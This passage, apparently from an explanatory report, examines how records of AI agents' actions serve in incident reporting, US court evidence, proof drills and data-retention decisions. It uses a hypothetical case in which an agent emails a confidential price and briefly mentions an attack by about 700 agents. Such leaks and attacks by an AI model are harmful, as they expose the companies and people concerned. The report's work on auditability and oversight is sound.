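The deadline also depends on when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's transcripts recorded the attack on Hugging Face from 11 July, but OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July. If the attack had met California's definition and counted as discovered on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. A developer that reads its logs late can therefore report late without missing the deadline. To enforce the rule, the state would need records of which staff saw which alerts, and when.

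The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more specific about what records should contain but has no legal force. Under its auditability principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outcomes, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. A court might still treat this advice as evidence of what careful developers do. The advice on influence is hard to follow because it requires a replay as well as a log.

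### If Kestrel sued

If the companies were American and Kestrel sued in federal court over the disclosure of its price, the Federal Rules of Evidence would determine which records the jury could see.

Kestrel would first have to authenticate the agent's log under Rule 901 by offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the file is what Kestrel says it is. An engineer could explain how the software produces the log and why the result is accurate. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify this in writing and certify a copy by its hash. The standard is low enough that an ordinary log without a hash chain can meet it. If the company claimed that someone had edited the log, the jury would usually still see it and decide how much of it to believe.

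The next obstacle is hearsay, which is a person's out-of-court statement that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because a program had made the assertion. The parts of the Harrow record would probably fare differently:

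| Item | Offered to show | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server's delivery entry | The email left at 09:02 | Not hearsay, because software made the entry automatically |
| Alice's request to the agent | She gave that instruction | Not hearsay, because giving the instruction is itself the relevant act |
| Alice's note, "Price matches row 14" | She had looked at the price list | Hearsay if the company offers it, but not if Kestrel offers it against the company |
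| The agent's written reasoning | The price came from its notes | Probably not hearsay, because an agent is not a person, but open to attack as unreliable |

The company might still get Alice's note admitted as a business record under Rule 803(6). It would have to show that someone with knowledge made the note at about the time of the event, in the course of regular business, and that making such notes was the company's regular practice. Kestrel could object that the circumstances made the note untrustworthy. Kestrel would have a much stronger objection to an explanation the company wrote after Kestrel complained, because the company would have written it with the dispute in mind.

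Federal rule-makers have also proposed Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The judge would then have to check, as with a human expert, that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. The rule-makers published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force, and under the usual rule-making calendar it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule-makers also drafted a rule on deepfakes but held it in reserve instead of publishing it with Rule 707.

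Rule 707 would probably not affect the mail server's timestamp. It might well apply to a graph in which a language model infers that the email derived from the agent's notes, or to a count that a model produced by reading transcripts, such as the figure of about 700 attacking agents.

Admitted evidence still has to persuade the jury. In most civil cases, Kestrel would have to show that its account is more likely true than not, much as in England. The replay that found at least an 87% chance that the email depended on the notes could help Kestrel meet that standard, but it would leave far too much doubt for a criminal conviction.

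If the log has disappeared, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when the company should have kept it because it expected a lawsuit, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace it from another source. If the loss harms Kestrel's case, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing log. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive Kestrel of the log before telling the jury to assume it was unfavourable or deciding the case against the company.

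The lost authorisation log in Zhao's email case might therefore have different consequences in court than in an audit, because a judge would ask why the log was lost, while Zhao's auditor reports "undecidable" whatever the reason.

The rule does not penalise a company for never creating logs, or for deleting them on a normal schedule before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. A company that cared only about avoiding sanctions would have some reason to record very little, but it would then have little evidence to defend itself.

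### Proof drills

Companies rarely find out whether their records are good enough until someone demands them. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that they practise. In a proof drill, staff from several departments choose one recent decision that AI influenced and try to assemble a complete file on it within a fixed time. The file has four parts:

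- **What happened:** the input, the system's output, any human edits and the final action, all with timestamps.
- **The system in force:** the version of the model, its instructions and key settings, and approvals for any major changes.
- **The chain of reliance:** the inputs that shaped the outcome and where they came from.
- **Accountability and learning:** who was responsible for the review, what checks took place and what changed afterwards.

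An independent reviewer should be able to follow the file from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some kinds of work, adjusted according to the risk. If a drill fails, a named person should fix the gap, and then another drill should be held. A failed drill does not prove wrongdoing. Regulators could use the same exercise by asking for one file during a routine inspection.

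For the Harrow email, the third part would be the hardest to complete, because staff would need a replay. The four parts identify the reviewer, but they don't cover whether that person had time to intervene or what the company would need in order to undo the action, both of which an investigator might want to know.

One drill also says little about the rest of the company's records. If a share p of its cases have a gap, and it picks n cases at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

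1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one case in ten has a gap, four drills a year have a 34% chance of finding a gap and twelve have a 72% chance. The company would need 29 drills to reach 95%. It also has to choose the cases at random, because staff who pick a case may choose one they know is complete.

Unlike a scripted run, a proof drill on a real case can't test whether the staff reach the right conclusion, because nobody knows the true answer. Bouzoukas reports no trial results, so the proposal relies on experience with similar exercises in cybersecurity.

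### The case against recording everything

European data protection law discourages companies from keeping every prompt, document and tool result for as long as possible. Companies may hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Full traces of the hiring agent would contain every applicant's CV, along with anything else the agent happened to read.

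Such a store is also a target for intruders. With content capture on, they could find Kestrel's price in the trace as well as in the price list.

Storage is cheap. At 100 kilobytes a run, 10,000 runs a day would take up about 183 gigabytes over six months. But the company would also have to protect the records of those 1.8 million runs, answer people's requests to see or erase their data, and search the records when lawyers ask.

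In an American lawsuit, each side can demand records from the other that are relevant and proportionate to the case, including records kept for a different reason. In May 2025, The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright obtained an order requiring it to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion. That duty ended for new data in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who mostly had nothing to do with the dispute.

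Deleting logs early is also risky, because disputes can start long afterwards. The AI Act's six months is a minimum, and the retention period must also suit the system's purpose. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office will supervise many agents whose makers also built the underlying model, and it can impose fines up to five years after an infringement. It can also order a company to retain data, but that won't restore logs the company has already deleted after the six-month minimum.

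One compromise is to keep more records for higher-stakes actions. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) proposes keeping full records of who authorised an agent, and within what limits, only when the agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. For an agent that books meetings, Neely considers a chat log enough. Neely's example to follow is a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could refund up to $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the AI model stopped a $40 refund.

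People may not know what is at stake when an agent acts. The Harrow agent opened the price list in a routine read, which became important only when the agent sent the email eight seconds later. If the company had kept full records only of emails, it would have the text that leaked the price but not the input that explained the leak.

The company could deal with much of this by holding the full trace of every run for 30 days, then keeping it only if the run sent something outside the company, changed an important record or led to a complaint. For other runs it would keep the times, tool names and permissions, and it could store hashes so that deleting the content did not break the log. As soon as it had reason to expect a lawsuit, it would have to stop deleting anything relevant. If someone complained after 30 days about a run that had seemed harmless, the content would still be gone. For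 the hiring agent, the company should treat every rejection as high-stakes from the start, because an applicant may not ask for an explanation until months later.
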